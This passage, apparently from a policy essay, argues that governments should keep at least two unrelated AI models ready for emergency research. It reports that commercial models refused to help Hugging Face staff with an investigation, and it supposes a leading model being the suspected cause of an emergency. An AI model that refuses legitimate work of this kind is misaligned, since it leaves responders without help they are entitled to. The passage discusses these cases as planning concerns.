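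Responders would also need an AI system they could use and trust. Hugging Face's staff had to switch models partway through their investigation in July because the commercial ones refused to help. In a worse emergency, the best research model might be the suspected cause, or officials might have switched it off. A government that plans to rely on AI for research should therefore choose at least two unrelated models in advance, check that each will do the work, and reserve the computing power to run them.
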